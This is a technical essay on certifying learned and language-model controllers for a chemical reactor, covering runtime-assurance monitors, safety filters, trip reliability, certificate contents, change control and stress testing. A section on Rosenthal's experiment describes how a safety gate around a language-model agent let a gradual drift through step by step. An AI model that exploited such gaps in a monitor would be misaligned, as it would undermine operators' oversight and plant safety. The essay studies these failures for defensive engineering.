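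An independent safety layer has already worked when the controller, a human pilot, had stopped functioning. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system compared the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow during one fixed recovery manoeuvre, and used no model of the pilot.

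### Recoverable states and the switching rule

The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s and combines an untrusted controller, a verified fallback controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control, although many published examples are vehicles.

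Engineers first define the allowed states, which for the reactor are those below 370 K. Some allowed states inevitably lead to forbidden ones. A car that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² and is 2 m from a wall can stop if it is moving at 2 m/s, but at any higher speed it will hit the wall. The engineers therefore need a smaller set, the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them as states from which the fallback keeps the system inside the same set from then on.

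Unreacted material in the reactor is like the car's speed, because it can still release heat. Suppose the fallback opens the cooling valve fully and stops the feed. It might be able to reverse a temperature rise from 362 K if the tank holds little reactant, but only from 356 K if it holds a lot. The boundary therefore depends on both temperature and concentration, so a monitor that reads only temperature must be set for the worst-case concentration.

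The decision module must switch to the fallback before the reactor reaches that curve. A common allowance is the fastest possible rate of change of the state multiplied by the time between checks. A plant engineer would add the time the valve takes to move to the time between checks. If the temperature can rise by at most 0.2 K per second, the module checks every 5 seconds and the valve needs 10, the allowance is 0.2 × 15 = 3 K. The fallback then takes over at 359 K in the first case and at 353 K in the second. Because 353 K is only 3 K above the setpoint, the fallback would often take over from the policy unnecessarily in the second case.

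A separate rule determines when the policy gets control back. If the policy resumes as soon as the reactor is back inside the boundary, control may switch between the policy and the fallback every few seconds. Designers can instead keep the fallback in control until the temperature has settled, or until an operator has investigated the cause.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback's response at every check. Calculating it in advance makes each check fast, but for complicated processes the calculated set is usually smaller than the true one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced this problem by calculating many regions beforehand and combining those that fit the current conditions. On a small mobile robot, each decision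 took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

Simulating during operation needs more computing power but can relax the demands on the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. Even model predictive control (MPC) or another neural network could then serve as the fallback, though the checks still depend on a model of the plant.

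### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the controller's request only as much as necessary. Engineers describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. The system stays inside if, under suitable smoothness conditions, every action u satisfies

∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) = 0,

where F(x, u) is the rate at which the state x changes under that action. The left-hand side is the rate of change of h, so the condition says that on the boundary the system may move along it or inwards, but never outwards. If the boundary is simply 365 K, then h = 365 − T, and the condition forbids any valve position that lets the temperature rise at 365 K. Suppose the policy asks for a valve opening of 40% when 55% would hold the temperature steady. The filter sets 55%, whereas Simplex would hand the reactor to the fallback.

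The condition is useless if no valve position can satisfy it. When the tank contains a lot of reactant, even full cooling might not hold the temperature at 365 K, so h has to depend on concentration as well. Filters used in practice also start to restrict the controller slightly before the boundary, to allow for delay.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters intervene. Hobbs and colleagues expect smooth adjustments from a filter and abrupt ones from Simplex. Jäger and colleagues warn that filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the boundary switch the restriction on and off, which wears out valves. They also worry that a filter's calculation might not finish in time. This is a serious objection for a small robot, but less so for a reactor where a delay of several seconds is acceptable.

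### The trip still has to work

Even a certified trip fails sometimes, and the number of accidents depends on how often the plant needs it. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the operator and the relief valve, so that every failure of the trip counts as an accident. Then

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand.

Suppose the trip fails on 0.005 of demands, which is within SIL 2, and the company tolerates 10⁻³ accidents a year. If a cooling failure once in ten years is the only demand on the trip, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, half the tolerable rate. If the policy's mistakes bring the total to one demand a year, the accident rate with the same trip and the same certificate is 5 × 10⁻³ a year, five times the tolerable rate.

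The company can accept at most 0.2 demands a year. Cooling failures use up half of that, which leaves one demand in ten years for the policy and its safety layer together. If the policy headed for the 370 K trip once a month, the monitor and fallback would have to stop all but one in 120 of those excursions. But unless they meet the requirements for a safety system, IEC 61511 lets the analyst credit them with reducing demands by a factor of ten at most. The policy could then head for the trip no more than once a year, and somebody would have to show that it stays within that limit.

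Alternatively, the company could buy a better trip. One that failed on 0.0005 of demands, within SIL 3, would keep the accident rate tolerable with up to two demands a year. At that limit, the reactor would shut down about every six months.

### Sensors, models and safe states

The calculation assumes that the monitor works when the policy doesn't. *S3A* (2012) separates the two by moving the monitor and fallback to their own processor, where a fault or malware in the main controller's computer is less likely to reach them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection still depends on the decision module and the fallback executing correctly.

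A separate processor doesn't help if both computers read the same faulty thermometer, so the trip has its own. Simple checks can catch some sensor faults, for instance by flagging a temperature that hasn't changed for ten minutes or that doesn't match the warmth of the outgoing cooling water. The monitor also needs its own estimate of concentration, which plants often can't measure directly. If it takes that estimate from the policy's software, it is no longer independent of the policy.

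The monitor's model of the plant can also be wrong. Deposits build up inside cooling jackets, and a jacket that has lost 20% of its heat transfer removes slightly less heat at 360 K than a clean one at 350 K (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), while the reaction releases twice as much heat at 360 K as at 350 K. A recoverable set calculated for the clean jacket would then include states from which the fallback can't recover. Hobbs and colleagues note that a proof based on a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can calculate the set for the dirtiest jacket they will permit, but this makes the set smaller, so the fallback takes over more often.

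Every design also needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle. Closing the feed works for the reactor as long as the tank holds little unreacted material. If operators load the whole batch at the start, there is no feed to close, and once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the only options left are to quench it or dump the contents. A power grid is harder still, because disconnecting a generator to protect it can overload the others. For such processes, the recoverable set may be so small that the untrusted controller rarely runs.

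### The price of intervening

Monitors also intervene when they don't need to. A monitor that checks the reactor every 5 seconds makes about 6.3 million checks a year, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million per check would cause about six unnecessary interventions. If each one shuts the reactor down, the plant loses product, and operators have to restart the reactor by hand, through temperatures and concentrations it rarely reaches in normal operation. The F-16 system's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Plant operators can also bypass a monitor that keeps stopping production.

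Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real excursion. A more accurate model can reduce both. A controller that stays away from the boundary can too, which is another reason to care about the quality of the untrusted controller.

In some plants, the fallback is a person. At ENEOS, operators used to adjust the distillation column about every 15 minutes, but they had far less practice after the learned controller took over. If lack of practice raised the reactor operator's chance of mishandling the alarm from one in ten to one in two, the vessel would burst five times as often, even if the policy, the trip and the relief valve stayed the same. Regular simulator drills would help keep operators in practice and let the company measure the error rate instead of assuming it.

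### A language model behind a gate

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a safety layer around a language-model agent on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes the agent, based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products. Before each proposal took effect, a rule-based gate ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the run broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted. A model predictive control (MPC) layer then adjusted the flows to meet the accepted targets.

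Rosenthal first compared the ungated agent with MPC on its own. When the column started away from its targets, the agent's 95th-percentile accumulated purity error was much lower, at 58.6 against 162.1 for MPC. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the agent's error was about ten times MPC's, at 3.90 against 0.38. A second language model also handled disturbances worse than MPC, but its error was only 1.7 to 2 times as large.

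In 6 of 10 runs at a high feed rate, the ungated agent treated the drifting purity as its new target and followed it further and further from the specification. The gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but no run returned to the original specification within the simulated hour, because the gate had already accepted the first small steps of the drift. Each step was harmless over the next 30 minutes, but together they were dangerous. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last target it had accepted was also wrong.

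A Simplex monitor would instead check whether a verified fallback could still recover, and then hand over to it. Rosenthal's gate had no such fallback. One extra line in the agent's instructions fixed the drift, cutting failures from 6 in 10 to none in 10. The repair had to be made in the agent, which a purely protective approach would leave unexamined.

In a larger set of tests, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. Of these blocks, 534 occurred because the specified top purity, 99%, was also the upper safety limit. After a disturbance, MPC often settled between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a percentage point above that limit, and the gate blocked the next proposal even when the agent had asked for 99%. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the gate had no earlier target to fall back on.

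Product that is 0.06 percentage points too pure endangers nobody, so most of these blocks provide little evidence about whether the gate can prevent accidents. They do show how easily a badly placed limit can stop a plant. The gate was still useful in 318 cases, where it replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification. However, it made its forecasts with an exact copy of the simulated column, which no real plant could provide, so the experiment doesn't test the problem of the fouled jacket.

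### A learned policy on the wrong plant

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested a wrong model, but on simulated balancing tasks rather than industrial processes. Their policies chose a control action and how long to hold it. A monitor predicted the next state with a simplified model. If the predicted state crossed a limit, a conventional controller took over for one short step.

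The researchers then changed the mass of each machine by 30% without giving the policy the new value or adjusting the monitor and fallback. In separate tests, they kept the mass normal and applied a constant push. They ran 100 episodes for each condition. The table gives the percentage of control steps on which the monitor overrode the policy.

| Condition | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Two-dimensional drone |
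| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal mass | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 30% lighter | 30.5 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% heavier | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 30% lighter, policy trained on varied masses | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 30% heavier, policy trained on varied masses | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Strongest constant push | 88.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

Haroon and colleagues report that every episode under disturbance finished safely and their policies stayed stable at every mass they tested. This is good evidence that a safety layer can tolerate a moderately wrong model. The results also support the demand-rate argument, because a policy that needed no intervention on the normal pendulum needed it on almost a third of steps on a lighter one. Under the strongest push, the fallback made most of the decisions, so a plant in similar conditions would mostly be running its old controller despite having paid for a learned one.

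Training on varied masses removed the overrides on the lighter pendulum, but not on the heavier one. So better training can make the safety layer override the controller much less often, and testers have to check in which conditions it does.

The team also tried a three-dimensional drone whose fallback failed their own mathematical check. In the simplified model, small deviations could grow by about 19% per step under the fallback. The monitor never overrode the final policy in the published tests, including those with changed mass and disturbances. The policy did well, but the tests never used the fallback, so they provide no evidence that it would have worked. An engineer who sees zero interventions in a test report should check whether anyone deliberately forced the controller to fail.

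### What remains to certify

If the safety layer is sound, nobody has to prove that the policy chooses a sensible valve position in every state, or explain what its parameters mean. This matters most for language-model agents, for which no such proof is likely soon. If the layer can keep all of the policy's possible requests from affecting the trip, it could justify moving the policy from usage level C to level D.

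The assessor still has to certify the safety layer itself: its sensors, its plant model with the permitted amount of fouling, the time it needs to act, and a fallback that works from every state where it might take over. If the process has no safe state within reach, the layer isn't enough to show that the system is safe, and the controller needs its own safety evidence.

The assessor also needs a limit on how often the policy triggers the safety layer, and the conditions under which that limit holds. For the reactor with an ordinary monitor, the limit was once a year. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, retraining the policy leaves the proof of the monitor intact, but it can change how often the monitor intervenes, so engineers have to measure that again for each new version. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance doesn't replace some confidence in the main controller.

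## What would a certificate have to specify?

A certificate for the reactor's learned policy would show a plant engineer which controller an assessor tested, where it may run and how often it may push the reactor towards the trip. Nobody has yet published a recognised template for process controllers, but rules for medicines factories, aircraft and medical devices supply many of the parts. The table fills in those parts for the reactor, using illustrative figures.

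| Entry | For the reactor |
| --- | --- |
| Exact system | Policy version 3.2, with a checksum of its weights; versions of the software that reads the sensors and moves the valve; the computer it runs on. For a language-model agent, also the base model, prompts, tools and sampling settings |
| Operating envelope | Normal running from 345 K up to the handover boundary (353–359 K, depending on concentration); cooling water at 290–300 K; a jacket that has lost at most 20% of its heat transfer; no start-ups or shutdowns |
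| Actions and authority | Sets the cooling valve between 10% and 100% open without approval; can't change the feed, the alarms or the trip |
| Hazards considered | Falling coolant flow, a sticking valve, a stuck or drifting thermometer, a surge in the feed, a wrong command from the policy itself |
| Measurable requirements | After a dip in coolant flow, the temperature stays below 365 K for an hour in at least 99% of cases, with 95% confidence (and a similar line for each other hazard) |
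| Behaviour outside the envelope | The fallback takes over, closes the feed and opens the cooling valve fully; an alarm sounds; only an operator can switch the policy back on |
| Time to a safe state | Cooling valve fully open within 15 seconds of crossing the boundary; temperature falling within 45 seconds |

A product name and version number won't identify a language-model agent. In Rosenthal's distillation experiment, one extra line of instructions stopped the agent's drift, so an engineer who edits a prompt has in effect installed a different controller. A company that rents its base model over the internet may also receive a new model under the old name. *Annex 22*, draft rules from July 2025 for AI in medicines factories, comes from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. It would require manufacturers to put a tested model under configuration control and have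 measures to detect unauthorised changes. The reactor's control software could recompute the checksum at every start and block any policy that doesn't match.

The envelope has to describe combinations of conditions, because the temperature from which the fallback can recover depends on the concentration. Separate ranges for each sensor would allow the tank to be hot and full of reactant at the same time.

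A controller's authority is easy to understate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts while a person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time (Level 2), and AI that acts under remote monitoring or with nobody involved (Level 3). The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. Level 3 describes the reactor's policy better than Level 2, because an operator who watches fifty loops doesn't really oversee a valve that moves every few seconds. A supplier would probably still call the policy Level 2, because operators can switch it off. EASA (2026) has warned aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

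The time limits come from the reactor's physics. At the worst-case rate of 0.2 K per second, the temperature climbs 9 K in 45 seconds, from 359 K to 368 K, just short of the trip. Such limits rule out some controllers. In *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026) describe a language-model system for a mine's control room that took between 70 and 130 seconds to answer each of four queries. They rightly don't propose it for fast control, since at 0.2 K per second the reactor goes from 350 K to its trip in 100 seconds.

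### A card for the test results

*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko et al., 2025) offers a reporting format that could cover part of the certificate. The card records the version and provider of a model and its dataset, the intended use, the range of conditions, the test results and the known limitations. Under the accompanying protocol, developers fix random seeds, record software versions and split the data by date, so that they never train on readings from after the test period. They also leave gaps between the training and test periods, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. Then they can inject sensor faults of increasing severity and plot how quickly performance degrades.

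Windmann and colleagues filled in an example card for a program that forecasts penicillin concentration in a simulated industrial fermentation. The reactor's monitor needs a similar program to estimate concentration, and this kind of card would suit that program well.

The card would suit the policy less well than it suits an estimator. An estimator doesn't alter the process, so developers can test it on recorded data. The policy's valve movements affect its own next readings, so testers have to run it in a simulator or a plant. Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that the card documents the model and not the integrated system. It has no field for the fallback or the time to a safe state, so an assessor could attach it to the certificate but not use it as one.

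### Turning a hazard into a requirement

Suppose the reactor shares its cooling water with a neighbouring unit, which sometimes draws so much that the reactor's flow falls by up to 30% for ten minutes. A HAZOP team might write "less flow, possible overheating, controller should respond", but "should respond" is too vague to test.

The engineers can start from the number of demands the trip can tolerate. With an ordinary monitor in place, the policy may head for the trip at most once a year. Say they allot a fifth of that allowance to flow dips and divide the rest among the other hazards. If plant records show 20 dips a year, then

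0.2 excursions per year ÷ 20 dips per year = 0.01 excursions per dip.

The policy must therefore handle at least 99% of dips on its own. Testers have to switch off the monitor and fallback in the simulator, because the allowance of one excursion a year already accounts for them.

The trip acts at 370 K, but no simulator is exact, so the engineers might set the test limit at 365 K. They also have to choose how long to watch. The slow drift that got past Rosenthal's gate is a reason to keep watching after the flow recovers. The requirement could then read:

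*For coolant-flow dips of up to 30% lasting up to ten minutes, anywhere in the operating envelope, the reactor temperature stays below 365 K for 60 minutes from the start of the dip in at least 99% of cases, with 95% confidence.*

At this confidence level, a policy whose true failure rate is above 1% of dips has at most a 5% chance of passing. Meeting that standard takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Software can also score each run by how close the temperature came to the limit.

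If testers draw dips as they occur in the plant, most will be shallow and will come when the tank holds little reactant. A policy that fails whenever a deep dip coincides with a high concentration of reactant could still pass, provided that such cases make up less than 1% of the total. They may become common if the neighbouring unit changes its schedule. PIC/S's draft addresses this by dividing the conditions of use into subgroups, each with enough test data and, where necessary, its own acceptance criteria. For the reactor, the 99% requirement should apply separately to deep dips at high concentration.

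### Where the threshold comes from

The limit of 365 K is fixed, and the 1% comes from the hazard analysis. This method links the test to the harm the company wants to avoid. It also depends on several estimates that a small factory may never have made, including how often dips occur and how reliable the trip is.

Engineers can instead require the new controller to be no worse than the present one. Under PIC/S, the acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the manufacturer has to know that performance. Plant records will usually supply it for steam use or product purity, but they are much less useful for rare accidents. If the old PID loop overheated the reactor once in ten years, its true rate could plausibly be anything from once in two years to once in 400. A better comparison is to run both controllers through the same simulated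 emergencies, although matching the old controller proves little if it was never good enough.

The draft says that models that keep learning in service, or that may give different outputs for the same input, should not be used in critical applications. This would exclude a language-model agent whatever its score, though a frozen policy could still qualify. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. It held a workshop on the exclusion in mid-2026, but the software supplier Scilife notes that the workshop left the draft unchanged.

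Guerin and colleagues propose thresholds that depend on the system's authority and on whether people can reverse its actions. Two are absolute and apply to every system: it must issue no harmful commands in scenarios critical to health, safety or the environment, and it must keep complete logs of every decision. A system that only makes suggestions must outperform a dispatcher working without it. One that acts after a person approves must succeed at 90% of tasks, weighted by importance, and follow a correct sequence of steps 85% of the time. A system may act alone only when its actions are bounded and reversible, and its thresholds then tighten towards the two absolute ones.

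The principle is sound, but the thresholds are poorly supported. Guerin and colleagues call 90% and 85% consistent with SIL 2, which permits a dangerous failure on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. A 90% success rate permits failure on one task in ten, which is 10 to 100 times looser. Not every failed task is dangerous, but the SIL 2 range can't justify that figure. Their better argument is that below roughly 85%, reviewers would have to reconstruct the system's reasoning themselves, and approval would save no time. They describe the figures as provisional and have not yet built the test harness or run a controlled evaluation. "No harmful commands" also needs a number of scenarios and a confidence level, since any finite test can miss a rare harmful command.

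Reversibility is also hard to judge in a chemical plant because it depends on the state of the plant. Closing a cooling valve for a minute does no harm if the tank holds almost no reactant, but if the tank is full, the reactor may be beyond recovery by the time an operator reopens the valve. An assessor would therefore have to classify actions together with the states in which the controller may take them.

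A certificate that counts how many criteria a controller meets still needs thresholds. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) used a language model to help check 324 robot-control models against 149 criteria for industrial readiness, and found that even the best met only a fraction. Such a count helps show where a technology is immature, but a controller that met 148 criteria and had no working fallback would still be unfit for the reactor.

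For hazards, the fixed limit is the best basis, because neither a comparison with the old loop nor a general success rate shows how often the trip will have to act. The comparison works well for product quality and energy use. Authority and reversibility help decide which actions need a safety requirement.

### Organising the evidence

Passing 300 simulated dips supports the certificate only if the simulator is accurate, the hazard list is complete and the handover works. A safety case sets out such dependencies. It starts with a main claim, such as "policy 3.2 heads for the trip at most once a year within its envelope", followed by the claims that support it, and then the test reports, calculations and plant records that support those.

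UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case for the whole product. It prescribes topics that the case must address but, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, no particular technology or design. The topics are useful because they make developers consider things they might prefer to leave out, but they are also the part of the standard that fits a plant worst. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contains long lists of prompts for cars and vans and does not specifically cover other applications. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). For the reactor, somebody would have to write new prompts about fouled jackets, wrong batch recipes and bypassed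 interlocks.

The University of York's SACE method also covers the whole system. It has eight stages and derives safety requirements from an analysis of the system in its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as a method for complex but known operating domains. A reactor fits that description in normal operation, but not during an upset that the HAZOP team never thought of. A plant would do better to use its existing HAZOP as an input to SACE than to start a second list of hazards.

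York's other method, AMLAS, covers the system's learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of evidence.

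The data stage is difficult to apply to controllers. The developers of a pedestrian detector can show which pictures they collected and why, but a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data by trying actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to such policies, with a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves open the problem that the reward function, though part of the training stage, influences which states the policy explores and therefore what data it learns from. If the reactor's reward function heavily penalizes temperatures above 355 K, the policy will learn to avoid them and gain little experience of what to do there. A chemical company using a language-model agent has a more basic problem, because it usually can't inspect the base model's training data at all.

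EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Developers take planned, systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required and copes with new data and disturbances. Learning assurance resembles AMLAS, but EASA doesn't present it as a safety-case method. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that EASA's guidance at the time didn't explicitly mention assurance cases, another name for safety cases.

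EASA acknowledges that some methods for assessing the most critical functions don't exist yet, so it will initially refuse learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment. Process plants could adopt a similar rule. However, the 2024 paper mainly covers learning from labelled examples and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) addressed both reinforcement learning and Level 3 in a proposed third issue, which was open for comment until August. Cost is another obstacle to copying aviation. An aircraft maker can spread the cost of certification over hundreds of identical aircraft, but two reactors of the same design may have different pipework, water supplies and operators. A supplier could assemble the AMLAS evidence once for each policy version, and each plant would then only have to argue that the policy suits its own reactor.

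### One-sided arguments

An engineer whose job is to argue that a reactor is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once the document seems convincing. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases, together with poor guidance on building arguments and a failure to capture uncertainty. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, the official review found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

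Defenders of safety cases can reply that a list of tests is open to the same bias, since a supplier can choose fifty easy scenarios and report a perfect score. In a safety case, the supplier at least has to give reasons for the choice, and a critic can challenge them. UL 4600's compulsory topics make omissions easier to spot. PIC/S's draft would also restrict selective reporting by requiring approval of the criteria before testing and a written justification for any test data left out.

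A company can go further and pay someone to argue the opposite, that policy 3.2 will burst the vessel. That person would look for a deep dip that comes when the tank is full. The weakness is that the critic needs the power to delay approval but may work for the company that wants it.

The objection is strongest when a persuasive document replaces tests. It is weaker against a safety case that explains why certain tests matter, provided the engineers set the pass marks in advance and can't lower them afterwards. But the claim that the hazard list is complete is a judgement, and it will never have a confidence level like the one for flow dips.

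### When the certificate should lapse

A certificate should end when the controller is retrained or its base model is replaced, even if the developer describes the new model as a minor improvement. If the model's provider withdraws the certified version, the plant has to return to its old controller until an assessor has certified the replacement.

New plant equipment can invalidate a certificate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a plant fits a larger cooling valve that takes 20 seconds to open instead of 10. With checks every 5 seconds and a temperature rise of 0.2 K per second, the monitor's allowance grows from 3 K to 5 K, so the fallback has to take over at 357 K instead of 359 K. PIC/S's draft covers cases like this by putting the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. The manufacturer must evaluate every change and fully justify any decision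 not to retest.

Drift should suspend the certificate. When deposits reduce the jacket's heat transfer by more than 20%, the reactor has left the envelope, but the certificate can apply again once someone has cleaned the jacket. The plant therefore has to measure the fouling. PIC/S would require regular monitoring of a model's performance and of whether its inputs still fall within the range for which it was tested.

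A certificate for a policy that keeps learning in service would be out of date after the policy's first update. The certificate would therefore have to either forbid online learning, as PIC/S's draft does for critical uses, or approve the updates in advance.

### Retesting after a change

Repeating every test gives the best evidence about a new version. This may take only a few hours of computing for a small policy in a fast simulator. Tests on real equipment take far longer, and a company that had to repeat them for every update might put off a security patch.

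Regression testing repeats a selection of earlier tests after a change. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and test those, but they cannot do this for a retrained network. The test set-up can also mislead them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual environment where the timing varied from run to run, so a different result after a software change would not necessarily have come from the change. They then ran the cart on rollers in a laboratory and found faults that had never appeared in the simulator. The cart's vision software often mistook a picture of a car for a bed, and a single mistaken brake command stopped the cart completely. A reactor simulator should therefore reproduce a run exactly when testers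 repeat it, and testers have to do some checks of a new version on the plant's own computer and valve.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third method for medical devices that use AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and checking them, and assesses their impact. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists four parts of the protocol: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with acceptance criteria the manufacturer sets in advance.

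A plan for the reactor might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the reactor's policy |
| --- | --- |
| Modifications | Retrain every three months with the latest measurements of jacket fouling; keep the same network design, inputs, output, authority and envelope |
| Protocol | Use the past year's plant records; run the tests for every hazard; reject the new version if it fails one, or if the fallback takes over more often than before; tell the operators; keep the old version ready |
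| Impact assessment | Retraining on quiet months could worsen the policy's behaviour near 360 K, so every training run includes a fixed share of hot scenarios |

The FDA keeps such plans narrow. Changes have to be specific, verifiable and within the device's intended use, and a change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria needs a new submission (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA also recommends limiting the number of modifications per plan (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). By the same standard, the reactor's plan couldn't give the policy control of the feed valve. A new base model would also be hard to cover, because nobody can specify in advance how it will differ.

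Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised plans in all three of its main approval routes for devices. The scheme relies on a regulator that reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, and no authority has that role for an ordinary plant controller. A plant would also take longer to detect a bad update. A widely used scanner may process thousands of images in the week after an update, enough to expose a fall in accuracy. The reactor has about 20 flow dips a year, so even if retraining raised the policy's failure rate from 1% to 10%, the plant would see only about two failures in the following year. The tests before each update therefore have to catch the problem, and if the policy takes little compute to run in a simulator, the plan should require every test before every update.

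## How is a stress test for a controller built?

Testers use a stress test to find the conditions under which a controller fails, instead of sampling normal operation. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, a page from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that field trials can't replace such tests because testers usually can't control or repeat field conditions, so they can't compare one version of the software with the next. At the reactor, they also can't wait years for a particular pump to fail at a critical moment. They therefore connect the learned policy to a simulated reactor and decide what will go wrong, how to score the result and how to search for the worst cases.

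### Listing what can go wrong

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of more than 60 simulated tasks, mostly for robots. It groups disturbances into those that distort what the controller observes, those that alter its action on the way to the machine, and those that change the machine or its surroundings. For the reactor, examples are a false thermometer reading, a sticking valve and a fouled jacket. The testers' list might begin like this, with illustrative figures.

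| Disturbance or fault | Range | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dip in coolant flow | 5–30% for 1–10 minutes | 20 times a year |
| Surge in the feed | 5–15% for up to 5 minutes | 4 times a year |
| Warm cooling water | Up to 300 K | Every summer |
| Fouled jacket | Up to 20% of heat transfer lost | Builds up between cleanings |
| Sticking cooling valve | Ignores changes smaller than 5% of its travel | Once in two years, unnoticed for a month |
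| Stuck thermometer | Repeats its last reading | Once in five years, noticed within a day |
| Drifting thermometer | Reads up to 5 K too low | Once in three years |
| Late readings | 2–20 seconds old | Several times a month |
| Conflicting information | Thermometer steady at 350 K while the outgoing cooling water gets warmer | Unknown |

The plant's HAZOP and maintenance records supply most of these entries, but lists from other plants can reveal gaps. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) groups the disturbances in the Tennessee Eastman process, a benchmark simulation of a chemical plant. Those that affect the reactor include warmer cooling water, a sticking valve, changes in heat transfer and a slow drift in reaction speed. The last is missing from the table above.

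How long a fault goes unnoticed can matter as much as how often it starts. A valve that sticks once in two years and goes unnoticed for a month is stuck 1/24 of the time, so an average of about 0.8 of the 20 flow dips each year will happen while it is stuck. A thermometer that sticks for one day in five years will coincide with a dip about once in 90 years. If the policy fails whenever a dip happens while the valve is stuck, that combination alone causes about 0.8 excursions a year, four times the 0.2 that the engineers allotted to dips. If dirty water both blocks the valve and causes the dips, the two will coincide even more often.

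Nobody knows how often controllers will receive conflicting information. Testers should include such scenarios but report the results separately, because using an invented likelihood to include them in the overall failure rate would distort it.

### Start, duration and stopping rule

Start states should come from the whole operating envelope, including its edges. A reactor that starts at 352 K full of reactant is harder to control than one that starts at 350 K with almost none. The start state also includes the controller's memory, such as a PID loop's accumulated error or a language-model agent's earlier messages. Testers who always reset the controller will miss failures that depend on this history.

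How long a test needs to run depends on how slowly the fault acts. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. Each scenario is first run with its faults but without an agent, to find when the plant would shut down. A failed reflux pump shut it down in seven minutes, but a pressure sensor that read too low took more than three hours. A controller that ignored the false reading would therefore have passed a one-hour test.

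In the scored runs, Vyas and Mercangöz keep each fault active until at least ten minutes after the time of the original shutdown, so an agent can't succeed just by waiting. They then watch for at least another hour. The certificate's 60-minute window is long enough for the reactor's flow dips, which end by themselves within ten minutes, but testing a drifting thermometer takes a much longer run.

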